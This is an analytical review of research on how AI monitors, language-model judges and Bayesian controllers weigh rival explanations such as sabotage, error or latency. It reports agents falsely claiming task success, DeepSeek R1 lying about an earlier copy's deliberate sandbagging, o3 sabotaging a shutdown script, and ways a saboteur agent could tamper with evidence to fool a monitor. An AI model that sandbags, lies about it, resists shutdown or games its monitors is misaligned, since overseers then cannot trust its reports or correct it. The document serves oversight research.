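In *HESP*, Liu and Wang (2026) tested a system that investigates security alerts while keeping a running list of possible causes. A program outside the language model, called a controller, keeps a probability for each of nine causes and updates all nine after every check. They built the system for organisations that can't send their security logs to an outside company and so depend on small models running on their own hardware.

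Each test case is an alert about a web service, with one of eight hidden causes. Three are attacks from outside: trying stolen passwords on many accounts, probing a database through web requests (SQL injection), and controlling an infected machine through disguised address lookups (DNS command-and-control). The others are an insider taking data, an administration panel open to the public, a component with a known weakness, an authorised security scan, and a false alarm from the company's own monitoring. The scan and the false alarm are harmless, and the other six need action. The list of possible causes also has a ninth entry, "other". An investigator can choose from ten checks, which use one to three units each, up to a total of ten units.

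### Three checks on an exposed admin panel

In one case, the alert reports a spike in failed logins and web errors, and the true cause is the open admin panel. All nine causes on the list start with a probability of 11.1%. After each check, the controller updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It looks up the likelihood of the result under each cause, meaning how often that cause produces it, in a table made before the investigation starts.

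| Entry | Start | Traffic sources look normal | Web requests look normal | Admin panel is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed admin panel | 11.1% | 23.8% | 32.7% | 96.6% |
| Vulnerable component | 11.1% | 23.8% | 32.7% | 0.5% |
| DNS command-and-control | 11.1% | 23.8% | 32.7% | 0.5% |
| SQL injection | 11.1% | 23.8% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Other | 11.1% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

The four causes missing from this table all drop to almost nothing after the first check. In the last step, the result "exposed" has a likelihood of 0.995 if the panel really is open and 0.005 under every other named cause. The published figures fit a likelihood of 0.5 under "other":

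0.327 × 0.995 ÷ (0.327 × 0.995 + 2 × 0.327 × 0.005 + 0.017 × 0.5) ≈ 0.97

To choose a check, the controller works out how much each one should reduce its uncertainty on average. This is the expected information gain:

EIG(check) = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result), where H = −Σ p × log₂ p

H is the entropy of the list in bits. It is zero when one cause is certain and 3.17 bits when nine causes are equally likely. The first check, on traffic sources, has five possible results. Four each point to a single cause and would leave about 0.8 bits. The fifth, "normal", has a 46% chance and would leave 2.2 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 1.43 bits, so the expected gain is 1.74 bits. The controller divides each check's expected gain by its cost and runs the check with the highest ratio.

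At every step, the language model in this case, Llama-3.1-8B, proposed reading the failed-login log, and the controller ignored the proposal. That log mainly separates the password attack from the other causes, so reading it was worth 0.51 bits of information at the start but only 0.04 by the third step, when the password attack was already very unlikely.

In the nightly-job case, the same measure would give an expected gain of zero for searching the command log that the agent had stopped.

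But information gain counts every distinction between causes equally, which may not suit an overseer. In the nightly-job case, the starting probabilities are 20% for sabotage, 5% for requested cleanup, 50% for latency and 25% for a misread instruction. Checking whether the agent's report names the deleted file gains 0.36 bits and moves the probability of sabotage to either 69% or 3%. A hypothetical second check perfectly separates latency from misreading but is equally likely to give either result under the other two causes. It gains 0.70 bits, so the controller would choose it if both checks used the same resources, yet it moves the probability of sabotage only to 16% or 27%. If the controller calculated the gain over just two groups, guilty and innocent, the first check would still gain 0.36 bits and the second only 0.01.

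### Models with and without the list

Liu and Wang also let the models choose their own checks and decide when to stop. In one set-up, the model saw only the results so far. In another, it also saw the controller's list. Each model investigated 72 alerts in each set-up. These are the error rates among the verdicts of two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 32 and 72 billion parameters:

| Model | Sees the list? | Incidents needing action called benign | Harmless incidents escalated | Wrong cause named |
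|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 4% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 37% | 17% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 2% | 0% | 6% |

The list reduced missed incidents without increasing false alarms, which few of the methods in earlier sections managed. But this isn't evidence that naming rival causes is enough, because the models without the list apparently had the names too. Every set-up used the same prompt template, which names all nine causes. The list added a probability for each cause and a record of which causes each result supported.

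Those probabilities were also unusually good, because in this comparison Liu and Wang calculated them from tables based on the simulation's own rules. A model that saw the list could therefore do well by trusting the highest probability. Liu and Wang did not choose these error rates as main outcomes before the study, and they twice corrected the answer key used to calculate the rates.

Even without probabilities, a list of causes can help a model keep track of what it has ruled out. McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, had models diagnose a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. The model guessed a fault each turn and learned whether it was right. Three open models often ran out of their ten turns, although crossing off wrong guesses would have guaranteed an answer within nine. A plain list of the faults already tried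 and those remaining cut these failures to under 8% of games. However, the game told the models when a guess was wrong, so the list only had to stop them from repeating it, whereas a monitor that wrongly suspects sabotage isn't told that it is wrong.

### Tables that the models could not write

Real investigations have no known rules to copy, so Liu and Wang made a second set of tables by counting results. A script that used no language model ran every check 20 times on practice versions of each cause and recorded how often each result appeared.

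Success was measured by completion, the share of alerts that ended with the right cause and at least one cited result that only that cause produces. With the counted tables and the controller choosing the checks, all three Qwen models completed 100% of cases, the same as with the designers' tables. Five practice runs worked as well as 20, and with a single run each model failed to complete at most one case. So few runs were enough because a cause in the simulation nearly always produces the same results.

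When the models wrote the tables themselves, completion fell to 6.9% for the 7B model and 37.5% for both larger ones. The two larger models completed every case of the insider, the authorised scan and the monitoring error, but no case of the other five causes. They could therefore confirm both harmless causes but only one of the six that needed action. A monitor with the same weakness could clear an agent much more easily than it could establish that the agent had done something wrong.

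### Choosing checks and knowing when to stop

The controller can also end an investigation. It does so when the leading cause reaches 80% and at least one current result supports it. Liu and Wang varied who chose the checks and who could stop. The table shows completion for three of the five models:

| Who chooses checks | Who can stop | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
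| Model | Model | 8.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Model | Either | 69.4% | 86.1% | 81.9% |
| Controller | Model | 93.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Controller | Either | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B never stopped by itself. In an earlier study it asked for another check in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when the leading cause had a probability above 99.9% and the prompt included a notice that no permitted check remained. Qwen2.5-7B also chose its checks badly, and completion rose from 8% to 64% when the controller picked them at random. Random checks made the 32B and 72B models perform worse, so their own choices were better than chance, but ranking the checks by information gain worked better still.

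The controller completed 91.7% of cases without a language model, at the lowest cost of any set-up. Adding small models improved it by almost nothing. Each check in the simulation returned a clear label such as "normal" or "exposed", so a language model had little to interpret.

Stronger models may have the opposite problem from Llama-3.1-8B and request too little information before answering. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each presented in three rounds, and let them request information one item at a time. The models obtained 57% of the available information in the first round but only 26% in the last, when they often made one or two requests before answering. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher overall (a correlation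 of 0.69), although better models might do both without one causing the other.

An outside stopping rule may help here too. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, studied a 7B model that diagnosed abdominal pain. The model's own score for when to stop was barely better than chance at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones. Without an outside rule, the model answered every case and got 30.8% wrong. With a rule that could pass cases to a doctor, it answered 79% of cases, with 16.9% wrong. Some of that improvement must come from sending the hard cases to a doctor. Collecting more information did not reduce errors overall, as the error rate was 28% from the patient's history alone and 34% after the full set of tests. Wu and Rus call these results exploratory because they had already seen the test answers during development, and their rule met its targets in only 6 of 20 repeated splits of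 the development data.

HESP's 80% rule has a weakness for monitoring because it applies equally to guilty and innocent causes. An investigation of the deleted script could stop with latency at 80% and sabotage still at 15%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating the case is only 5%.

### A cause that is not on the list

The true cause was never "other" in the tests or the practice cases. The counted tables therefore contain no data for "other", and the published figures are consistent with an entry for it that treats every possible result as equally likely.

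This lowers the probability of "other" relative to any named cause that predicts the result, even though it sounds neutral. A normal result from the traffic check has a likelihood of about 99% under four named causes but only 20% under "other", because the check has five possible results. Two ordinary results cut the probability of "other" from 11.1% to 1.7%. The effect resembles people's tendency to neglect the catch-all hypothesis.

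Suppose an alert has a cause that nobody listed, and the traffic sources, web requests, admin panel and component versions all look normal. Those four results rule out seven named causes. The probability of DNS command-and-control then rises to about 98%, although nobody has checked the DNS records, and the controller would stop and report an attack. Even if "other" started at 50%, the probability of a DNS attack would still be about 90%.

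In the tests, the controller reached this verdict by elimination, and it was correct because the true cause was always on the list. Liu and Wang's scoring still rejected it for lack of direct evidence, which accounts for all six cases that each model in the bottom row of the table failed to complete. When Qwen2.5-32B chose when to stop, it continued until it had read the DNS records, and it completed every case. Requiring direct evidence is a good protection when the list might omit the true cause, though it can seem fussy when the list is complete.

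In a scripted run, replacing only the "other" row with the designers' version raised completion from 87.5% to 100% and lowered the cost. A company could not easily do the same, because it would have to know what its unlisted causes look like.

HESP also has no way to add a cause during an investigation. A language model could propose one whenever a result is unlikely under every listed cause. That would not help in the DNS example, where every result fits a listed cause well. Asking the model for a new cause before accepting any verdict reached by ruling out the others would catch more of these cases.

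HESP gives every cause on the list the same starting probability, which suits a simulation where the causes are about equally common. A monitor should start from base rates instead, because with equal probabilities, the starting probability of an attack depends on how many malicious and benign causes the list includes.

### Replacements for the counted tables

A company that wanted such a list for its AI agents would need a likelihood for every combination of check and cause, such as how often an agent that is only trying to save time leaves a deleted file out of its report. Liu and Wang suggest getting these likelihoods from resolved cases, expert estimates, or a model's estimates corrected by data, but they don't say which would be accurate enough.

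Resolved cases could probably supply the rows for innocent causes. Confirmed sabotage is much rarer, so the company would have to stage it, and staged sabotage may differ from real sabotage. The company would also need far more than five runs per cause, because agents behave less predictably than the simulation. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from 20 runs is typically off by about 9 percentage points, and it takes 400 runs to reduce that error to 2 points.

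Newer models may write better tables than the 2024 models Liu and Wang tested. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system with the same design, in which an outside program updates the probabilities, chooses questions by information gain and stops at a threshold. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote a table for the same 18 diseases. The system diagnosed 70% of patients correctly with GPT-5.4's table and 64% with Gemini's, but each model had also generated the patients for its own test. When the researchers swapped the patients, accuracy fell to 52% and 42%. The two tables often listed different symptoms, which explains at least part of the drop. Where they listed the same symptoms, their likelihoods agreed closely, though both could be wrong.

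*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) helps to separate models' arithmetic from their estimates. Seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, judged the probability of an event directly and, in separate conversations, the probability of each hidden cause and of the event under that cause. Multiplying those last two probabilities for each cause and adding the results should give the direct answer. In fault-diagnosis problems that gave the rates as numbers, the two answers matched almost exactly for every model. In problems of various kinds that used words such as "usually", the models' estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about two in the odds, such as 67% when the answer was 50%. Some of that error comes only from disagreement about what "usually" means. Still, a current model could probably update the list of causes itself if someone gave it the right rates.

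Potash's comparison could also help an overseer spot bad estimates. When a model's two answers were far apart, its direct answer was two to five times as far from the truth as when they nearly matched. A monitor could run this test on its own verdicts without knowing the right answer.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) calculates information gain from the model's own predictions instead of a table. This substantially improved performance in the game of 20 Questions, but models have much less knowledge of why agents delete files than of animals and household objects. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports that models' stated probabilities in medical diagnosis often omit some of the information behind their decisions, although the omissions are small for the strongest models. It recommends testing such probabilities before relying on them.

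It may be most practical to start with a model's estimate and let real counts gradually replace it. Suppose a model estimates that saboteurs omit the file name 90% of the time, and the company treats this as ten observed cases, nine of them omissions. If saboteurs then omit the name in 12 of 30 staged runs, the combined estimate is 21 out of 40, or about 53%. After a few hundred runs, the model's guess would have little effect on the combined estimate.

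Even accurate likelihoods can give the wrong answer if the checks overlap. Suppose the agent leaves the file out of both its report and a separate change log, and each omission is nine times as likely from a saboteur. Treating the omissions as independent evidence raises the probability of sabotage from 20% to 95%. But if the agent copied one text from the other, the second omission adds no evidence, and the probability should be 69%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reduces this double counting by raising each likelihood to a power below one. A power of one half would give the correct 69% here, but the right power depends on how much the checks overlap, which the company would also have to estimate.

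Someone also has to turn a transcript into results the table can use. Liu and Wang examined one real recording in which an intruder had created a scheduled task with a name and folder that looked like part of Windows. A simple rule based only on the alert's text classified it as harmless. The logs showed that a person's account had created the task from another computer, while machine accounts had created all 17 comparable tasks. Recognising that difference requires interpreting the logs, and the simulation did that kind of interpretation for the controller.

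Liu and Wang did not test attackers who tamper with the evidence. An AI agent could do so, because it writes some of the evidence about itself. If a saboteur knew the monitor checks whether the report names the deleted file, it could name the file to look innocent.

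## What monitors of AI agents and language-model judges are asked to do

Anyone who runs a monitor can rewrite its prompt, whereas few companies will build a table of likelihoods for everything an AI agent might do. A direct test of the safeguard would run one monitor on the same transcripts with two prompts, only one of which asks for other explanations of the behaviour, and compare the miss and false alarm rates. None of the studies described here makes that comparison on a monitor of AI agents, but they change what a monitor or judge has to write, what it reads, or how it reaches a verdict. Some of these changes are similar to the safeguard.

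### Quotations to support a flag

Yang and colleagues compared two monitor prompts on some of their 3,010 test cases. Each task appears twice, once with a bad response and once with a good one. The bad responses include insecure code, answers that follow a wrong hint, and work that exploits a loophole in how it will be checked. For the wrong hints, the researchers kept a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint. This ruled out one benign explanation, that the model didn't know the answer, before any monitor reviewed the case.

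Across the 22 models, the trade-off between misses and false alarms was moderate (a correlation of −0.54). The first prompt asks only whether there was misbehaviour. The second also tells the monitor to name the type of misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote the passages that show it. A monitor that finds no misbehaviour doesn't have to quote anything to support that verdict.

| Model | Miss rate, verdict only | Miss rate, with quotations | False alarm rate, verdict only | False alarm rate, with quotations |
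|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

With the second prompt, all four models missed fewer bad runs. Qwen3-14B also raised fewer false alarms, but the other three raised many more. If 100 of every 100,000 runs were bad, Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch about eight more of them and flag about 22,000 more harmless runs.

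Yang and colleagues suggest that asking monitors for evidence encourages them to read too much into easily quoted text. This resembles the finding that people who explain one hypothesis come to believe it more. But the required format has the model write its verdict before the quotations, so the quotations can't have influenced the verdict unless the model first drafted them in hidden reasoning. The wording of the instructions may matter more. Under the second prompt, the monitor must look for misbehaviour and also for "misbehavior-driven features", a broader target. It must also be conservative and report nothing if the evidence is insufficient, which should have reduced flags, yet all four models flagged more cases overall.

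The researchers also tried showing the monitor labelled examples of good and bad responses. The average of the false-alarm and miss rates barely changed for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, rose by three percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell by five for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B improved only because its false-alarm rate fell from 39% to 29%, while its miss rate stayed the same.

After the small model Qwen3-8B was trained on examples of secure and insecure code, its miss rate for insecure code fell from 15% to almost zero, but its miss rate for coding answers that exploited a loophole rose from 43% to 90%. The training seems to have taught it one kind of guilty explanation at the expense of another. A monitor trained mostly on staged sabotage could likewise become worse at noticing other misbehaviour.

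Researchers could use the same cases to test the safeguard directly. With 1,505 bad responses, a change of about four percentage points in the miss rate would probably stand out from chance. The monitor would need to give a score instead of a yes or no, because otherwise a prompt that only made it flag less often could look like an improvement. A third prompt, asking for an equally long summary of the transcript, would help check whether any benefit comes just from writing more. One limitation is that in many of these cases the question is whether the response is bad at all, whereas in the nightly-job case everyone agrees that the agent deleted the script and the dispute is about why.

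### Evidence for and against

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a request for both sides. The study gave language models records of what programs had done on a computer and asked them either to decide whether an alert came from an attack or to find signs of an attacker stealing data, setting up a way to return later, or spreading to other machines. The benchmark covers 51 scenarios, some of them entirely harmless.

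The researchers wrote two prompts for each task. Under the first prompt for data theft, the model must describe the evidence that files were stolen. Under the second, it must give the evidence for theft, then the evidence against it, and weigh the two before rating suspicion as low, medium or high. The table shows the F1 score under the first prompt and then the second. In this comparison, the models read a condensed version of the logs.

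| Model | Stealing data | Setting up a way to return | Spreading to other machines | Deciding whether an alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.12 → 0.62 | 0.12 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.13 → 0.44 | 0.11 → 0.34 | 0.21 → 0.31 | 0.22 → 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.04 → 0.40 | 0.08 → 0.26 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.17 → 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 → 0.27 | 0.09 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.13 |

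Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, often with no change in the share of attacks caught. It may not be due to the two-sided format, because the second prompt also describes what attackers typically do, rules out common sources of false alarms such as temporary files, and tells the model to act as a security expert. Anand and colleagues credit most of the gain to the added detail about each task.

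The last column of the table supports them. The researchers found nothing that needed clarifying in the alert task, so they added the deliberation and the graded verdict to its second prompt but no comparable detail about attacks. Only Llama 4 Maverick improved. In a test with the original logs instead of the condensed ones, none of the four models improved on this task and three got worse, but that test had only three attacks. Deliberation without new knowledge about attacks seems to have helped most of these models little, much as reflection did little for medical students who didn't know the diseases.

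Even Llama's improvement may have come from the graded verdict. The researchers counted only "high" suspicion as a flag. When they counted "medium" as well, Llama's false alarm rate on the alert task rose by 66 percentage points, and it caught no more attacks. Llama had been rating harmless activity that looked odd as "medium", an option that a yes-or-no prompt does not offer.

The false alarm rate depended heavily on the model. With the second prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught all ten attacks in the alert task, but GPT-5 flagged 9% of the harmless sections of log and Gemini flagged 81%. Telling a model to deliberate therefore doesn't always stop it from flagging most harmless activity.

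Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files and programs. In one case, much like the nightly-job case, a scheduled task called "clear_logs" ran a file whose name suggested that it deleted security records. Gemini 2.5 Pro called this the "most damning evidence", and GPT-5 also treated the file's name as incriminating. The dataset's creators had labelled the activity harmless. A task with that name fits routine maintenance at least as well as an attack, and an attacker might well choose a less obvious name. The models could have raised this explanation before giving a verdict, but they gave it too little weight.

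A model asked "What evidence is there against an attack?" can look for something reassuring in the log, find nothing and move on. A more specific question might have worked better, though the study did not test it: "What routine job would produce this same record, and what else would that job leave behind?" To answer that, the model has to consider an explanation such as maintenance and then look for signs of it, such as the same task running every week.

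### What happens when one fact changes

Another approach is to alter the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tried this on alerts about possible money laundering in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*. Banks receive many such alerts, most about innocent customers, and investigators have to decide which to dismiss, watch or escalate.

One system first retrieves a bank's rules, the customer's details and the relevant transactions. A language model then recommends a decision, cites its evidence, and separately lists any missing evidence and any evidence against the recommendation. Next, the system slightly changes a fact the model identified as important, or removes a piece of evidence it cited, and runs the model again. If the model cited a payment to a risky company as decisive but reaches the same decision without it, its explanation was probably not the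 real basis for the decision. Its developers call these tests counterfactual checks.

| System | Share of escalated alerts that were suspicious | Share of suspicious alerts escalated | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 0.41 |
| With retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 0.59 |
| With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from retrieval. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the checks caught two more and avoided about nine false alarms. This would be useful if it held up, since few changes reduce both kinds of error. But Torres and colleagues report no margins of error and used synthetic data, so the difference could be due to chance or to features of the simulation.

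It's also unclear why the checks would improve decisions. The described procedure uses them to test an explanation and to report what would change the decision, but it doesn't specify how a failed check leads to a different decision. A scoring model trained on labelled alerts may also do part of the checking. If that model influenced the final decisions, it could account for the gain even if altering the facts contributed nothing.

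All three versions had to list contradicting or missing evidence, so the comparison doesn't test whether that request helped. The clearer benefit of the checks was better explanations. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the model adjusted its reasoning appropriately 76% of the time with the checks and 57% without them.

An overseer could use this idea with little effort. In the nightly-job case, sabotage should look much less likely if the agent's report names the deleted file. The overseer could add the file's name to a copy of the report and run the monitor again. If the score hardly changed, the monitor would not be using that clue, even if its explanation mentioned it. This test would expose a bad explanation, but it would not suggest a better one, such as latency, because it only changes facts related to sabotage.

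### Letting doubtful cases pass

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, reduced false alarms without asking its judges for other explanations. The judges are language models that check its products' output for problems such as unsafe replies to students, false claims and broken formatting. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the staff who reviewed the flags. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of checks and did not support 94% of them. In one incident, a supplier upgraded the model that judged factual accuracy, and the share of responses that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses had not got worse.

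The company made three changes to its 21 judges:

- It ran many of the judges up to five times on each response and raised a flag only if every run failed it.
- It chose the judge model separately for each kind of problem.
- It rewrote many of the instructions so that a response passed if the violation was a judgement call, or if the problem affected only a small part of the text.

On a test set of 2,482 responses, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 (0.6% of flags) to 43 (48.9%). Staff checked all the later flags by hand but dismissed some of the earlier ones with fixed rules, so the earlier count of correct flags may be a little low. The company used the same test set to choose the settings, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

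At least 30 of the 43 correct flags were for responses that were cut off or malformed. Of the other 58 flags, at most 13 were correct, or at most about 22%. This is still a large improvement, but questions about an agent's intentions are more like these other cases than like spotting a cut-off or malformed response.

Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately across all the judges, though their records suggest that the new instructions accounted for most of the effect. In an early trial with three of the judges, going from one run to three cut flags by about 40%. Most of the flagged responses therefore failed all three times, so the judges were often repeating the same mistake, not just varying at random.

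These changes are alternatives to the safeguard that address the same problem with less work, since a judge told to pass anything doubtful doesn't have to work out what else could explain it. But the overseer learns nothing about the cases that pass. In the nightly-job case, the deletion has a 20% chance of being sabotage and is a judgement call, so a monitor with these instructions would probably let every such deletion through, including the 80 that are sabotage. With a list of possible causes, someone would at least know to check whether the agent's report named the file.

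Repeated runs have a similar cost. Suppose that each run is independent, and that one run flags a blatant case 99% of the time, a subtle one 60% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time:

| Case | One run | All of three runs | All of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Subtle | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| Harmless | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The rule nearly eliminates false alarms and hardly affects blatant cases, but it misses most of the subtle ones. Real runs are less independent than this, so both effects would be weaker.

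MagicSchool's check for missed problems could not have revealed such a loss. The team wrote 570 severe failures, and after the changes the judges caught all of them. But the team had dropped borderline cases and kept only those that several language models also recognised as failures, so the set contains only cases that are easy for models. Some judges were also tested on as few as 12 cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

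In one harder case from the ordinary test set, a student in the middle of a conversation about schoolwork mentioned having written a note the night before, among other signs of distress, and the AI did not respond to these signs. The team rejected the candidate settings that passed this response. The team would learn much more about what softer instructions miss by testing on a set of subtle failures like this one.

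The company's approach suits its purpose of deciding what to fix in its products. Separate safeguards handle live conversations, and cases where the runs disagree stay on record at a lower priority. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the unanimous rule would be wrong for a system that has to block harm as it happens. An AI company could use the rule to sort flags for overseers, but should have someone read a sample of the split cases, since subtle sabotage would probably end up there.

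### Agents that wrongly report success

Agents sometimes report that they have finished a task when they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent could, for example, change a flight or return an order. A program compared the final state of the database with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those they told the customer that everything was done.

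Five language models judged, under several prompts, whether the agent had completed the task. The scores below are the chance that a judge rated a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success, averaged over the five judges. Random guessing would score 50%.

| What the judge received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 53% |
| The conversation without the agent's last message | 56% |
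| The full conversation and a checklist of five questions | 53% |
| The customer's requests and the tool records, without the agent's words | 54% |
| The full conversation and an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 52% |

The best result for any judge was 64%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the last message. Advani also tried a sceptical wording that included the guilty explanation, warning that agents sometimes claim to have finished without taking the required actions. No judge scored above 65% with this wording, or with a task description that included the actions the agent should have taken.

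These results seem to count against remedies that rely on better prompts, but the judges had little opportunity to follow the longer instructions. The general prompt told them to return only a verdict and a confidence, so a judge without hidden reasoning could not write out its answers to the checklist. The two judges that reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did no better, which suggests that the lack of space to write was not the only problem. Still, a fair test of rival explanations would have to let the monitor write them down.

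The judges seem to have trusted confident language. They rated agents that admitted failure as much more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success, although both had failed. A monitor with this habit would flag honest agents and pass dishonest ones. But trust in confident language can't fully explain the judges' poor accuracy, because they remained close to chance when they saw none of the agent's words.

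Simple classifiers that count words and phrases did much better, scoring about 83% on tasks they had not seen in training. Advani also reports that when each flagged 10% of conversations, such a classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Those two figures are not comparable, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases but about 45% of the judge's. At a rate of 45%, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of conversations. The gap between 83% and 64% is a fairer measure of the classifier's advantage.

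The classifiers also have weaknesses. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored at most about 70%. When a language model rewrote 50 honest admissions of failure as confident claims of success, one of the classifiers misclassified 10 of the rewrites. An agent trained to avoid detection could presumably evade the classifiers more often.

Checking the database provides evidence that neither more reasoning nor better word counts can replace. In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check whether a fix had worked, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks. The support tasks differed in other ways too, so the check may not explain the lower rate. Even so, if an agent says it has issued a refund, a program can quickly check whether the refund exists, without a judge having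 to weigh explanations for how sincere the message sounds.

### Explanations that come from the suspect

A database can show whether an agent did something but not why, so an overseer may want to ask the agent. Its answer could supply a cause that nobody had thought of, but it could also be a lie.

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, studied how language models respond to a suspect's account in invented criminal trials. Each of 20 models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views in 500 cases. The jurors gave one verdict without a statement from the defendant and one with it. Another model wrote the statements, which were about 15 sentences long and offered excuses, remorse or a plea for sympathy. A human expert had rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

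Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. The statement raised the average severity for 15 of the 20 models and lowered it for five, always by less than 0.6 points. Gemini 3 Flash was the most sympathetic, giving more lenient verdicts in 15% of cases and harsher ones in 5%. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient in 8% and harsher in 14%.

Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted the defendant without the statement but convicted after it, partly because of what the defendant had admitted. Other jurors believed defendants who resembled them. For most of the models, a match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background predicted leniency better than how much emotion or remorse the statement showed.

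The cases have no correct verdict, so Wu can't tell whether the statements made jurors more accurate. Some verdicts may also have changed by chance, since the models' answers can vary between runs. The jurors may have been so much harder to persuade than Advani's judges because they knew the defendant was accused, while the judges had no particular reason to suspect the agent. A monitor could be in either position, depending on how its prompt describes the agent.

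The jurors' reliance on sympathy shows why an overseer should treat an agent's explanation as a claim to check. How much the explanation should count depends on how often guilty and innocent agents would each give it. Suppose the agent in the nightly-job case says it deleted the script because it was slowing the job down. An agent that was cutting latency might say this 90% of the time, but a saboteur might say it just as often, since it's the obvious excuse. Agents with the other two innocent causes might say it only 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of latency rises from 50% to 68%, and the probability of sabotage rises from 20% to 27%. Both rise because the excuse makes the other innocent explanations much less likely, while the odds of latency against sabotage stay the same.

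It does give the overseer something to check. Suppose the folder held another script that was just as slow but recorded nothing. An agent that was only saving time might delete that script too in 80% of cases, and an agent acting for any other reason might do so in 10%. The probability of sabotage then falls to about 5% if the second script is gone and rises to 58% if it is still there.

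## Investigating whether a model's bad action was misalignment or a mistake

An overseer who can rerun the nightly job can test the agent's excuse directly. If the agent says it deleted the logging script to save time, the overseer can make the script fast, run the job a few dozen more times and see how often the agent still deletes it. In 2026, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, published a set of such investigations, a practice they call model forensics.

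*Model Incrimination*, the paper that followed, describes a two-step method. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and collect hypotheses about why it acted as it did. They then test the hypotheses, mainly by changing the prompt or the environment and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. Nobody knows for certain why a model did something, so investigators look for several independent tests that agree.

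The method can uncover causes that an overseer would probably never list. In one set-up, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had discovered that a test served the development of autonomous weapons, and had deliberately made it too easy. When someone later asked R1 if anything about the test was suspicious, it lied and said no in 46.9% of runs. That fell to 7.4% when the note instead came from a whistleblowing employee. Singh and Kroiz tentatively conclude that R1 lied mainly to stay consistent with what it took to be its own past behaviour.

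The model's stated reasons are less useful for settling why it acted. In another set-up, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email and often added a warning that the company's product helped persecute an ethnic minority. Removing the ethically troubling material cut these warnings from 65% of runs to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. But the model cited another reason more often than ethics.

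The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for model forensics with an example much like the nightly job, in which a model deletes oversight code and may only have been trying to reduce latency. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would find a way around it. The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the model knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it.

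By these definitions, sabotaging the log is misalignment and misreading an instruction is a mistake. Deleting the log to get latency under ten minutes is a mistake if the agent thought nobody needed it, but misalignment if the agent knew the developer wanted it, even if the agent had nothing to hide. The definitions don't clearly cover an agent that suspects it may be doing harm and doesn't check.

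### Models that disabled a shutdown mechanism

In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged a shutdown script to keep solving maths problems. It sometimes did so even when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. One explanation is that the model was trying to preserve itself. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the alternative explanation that the model had two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which took priority.

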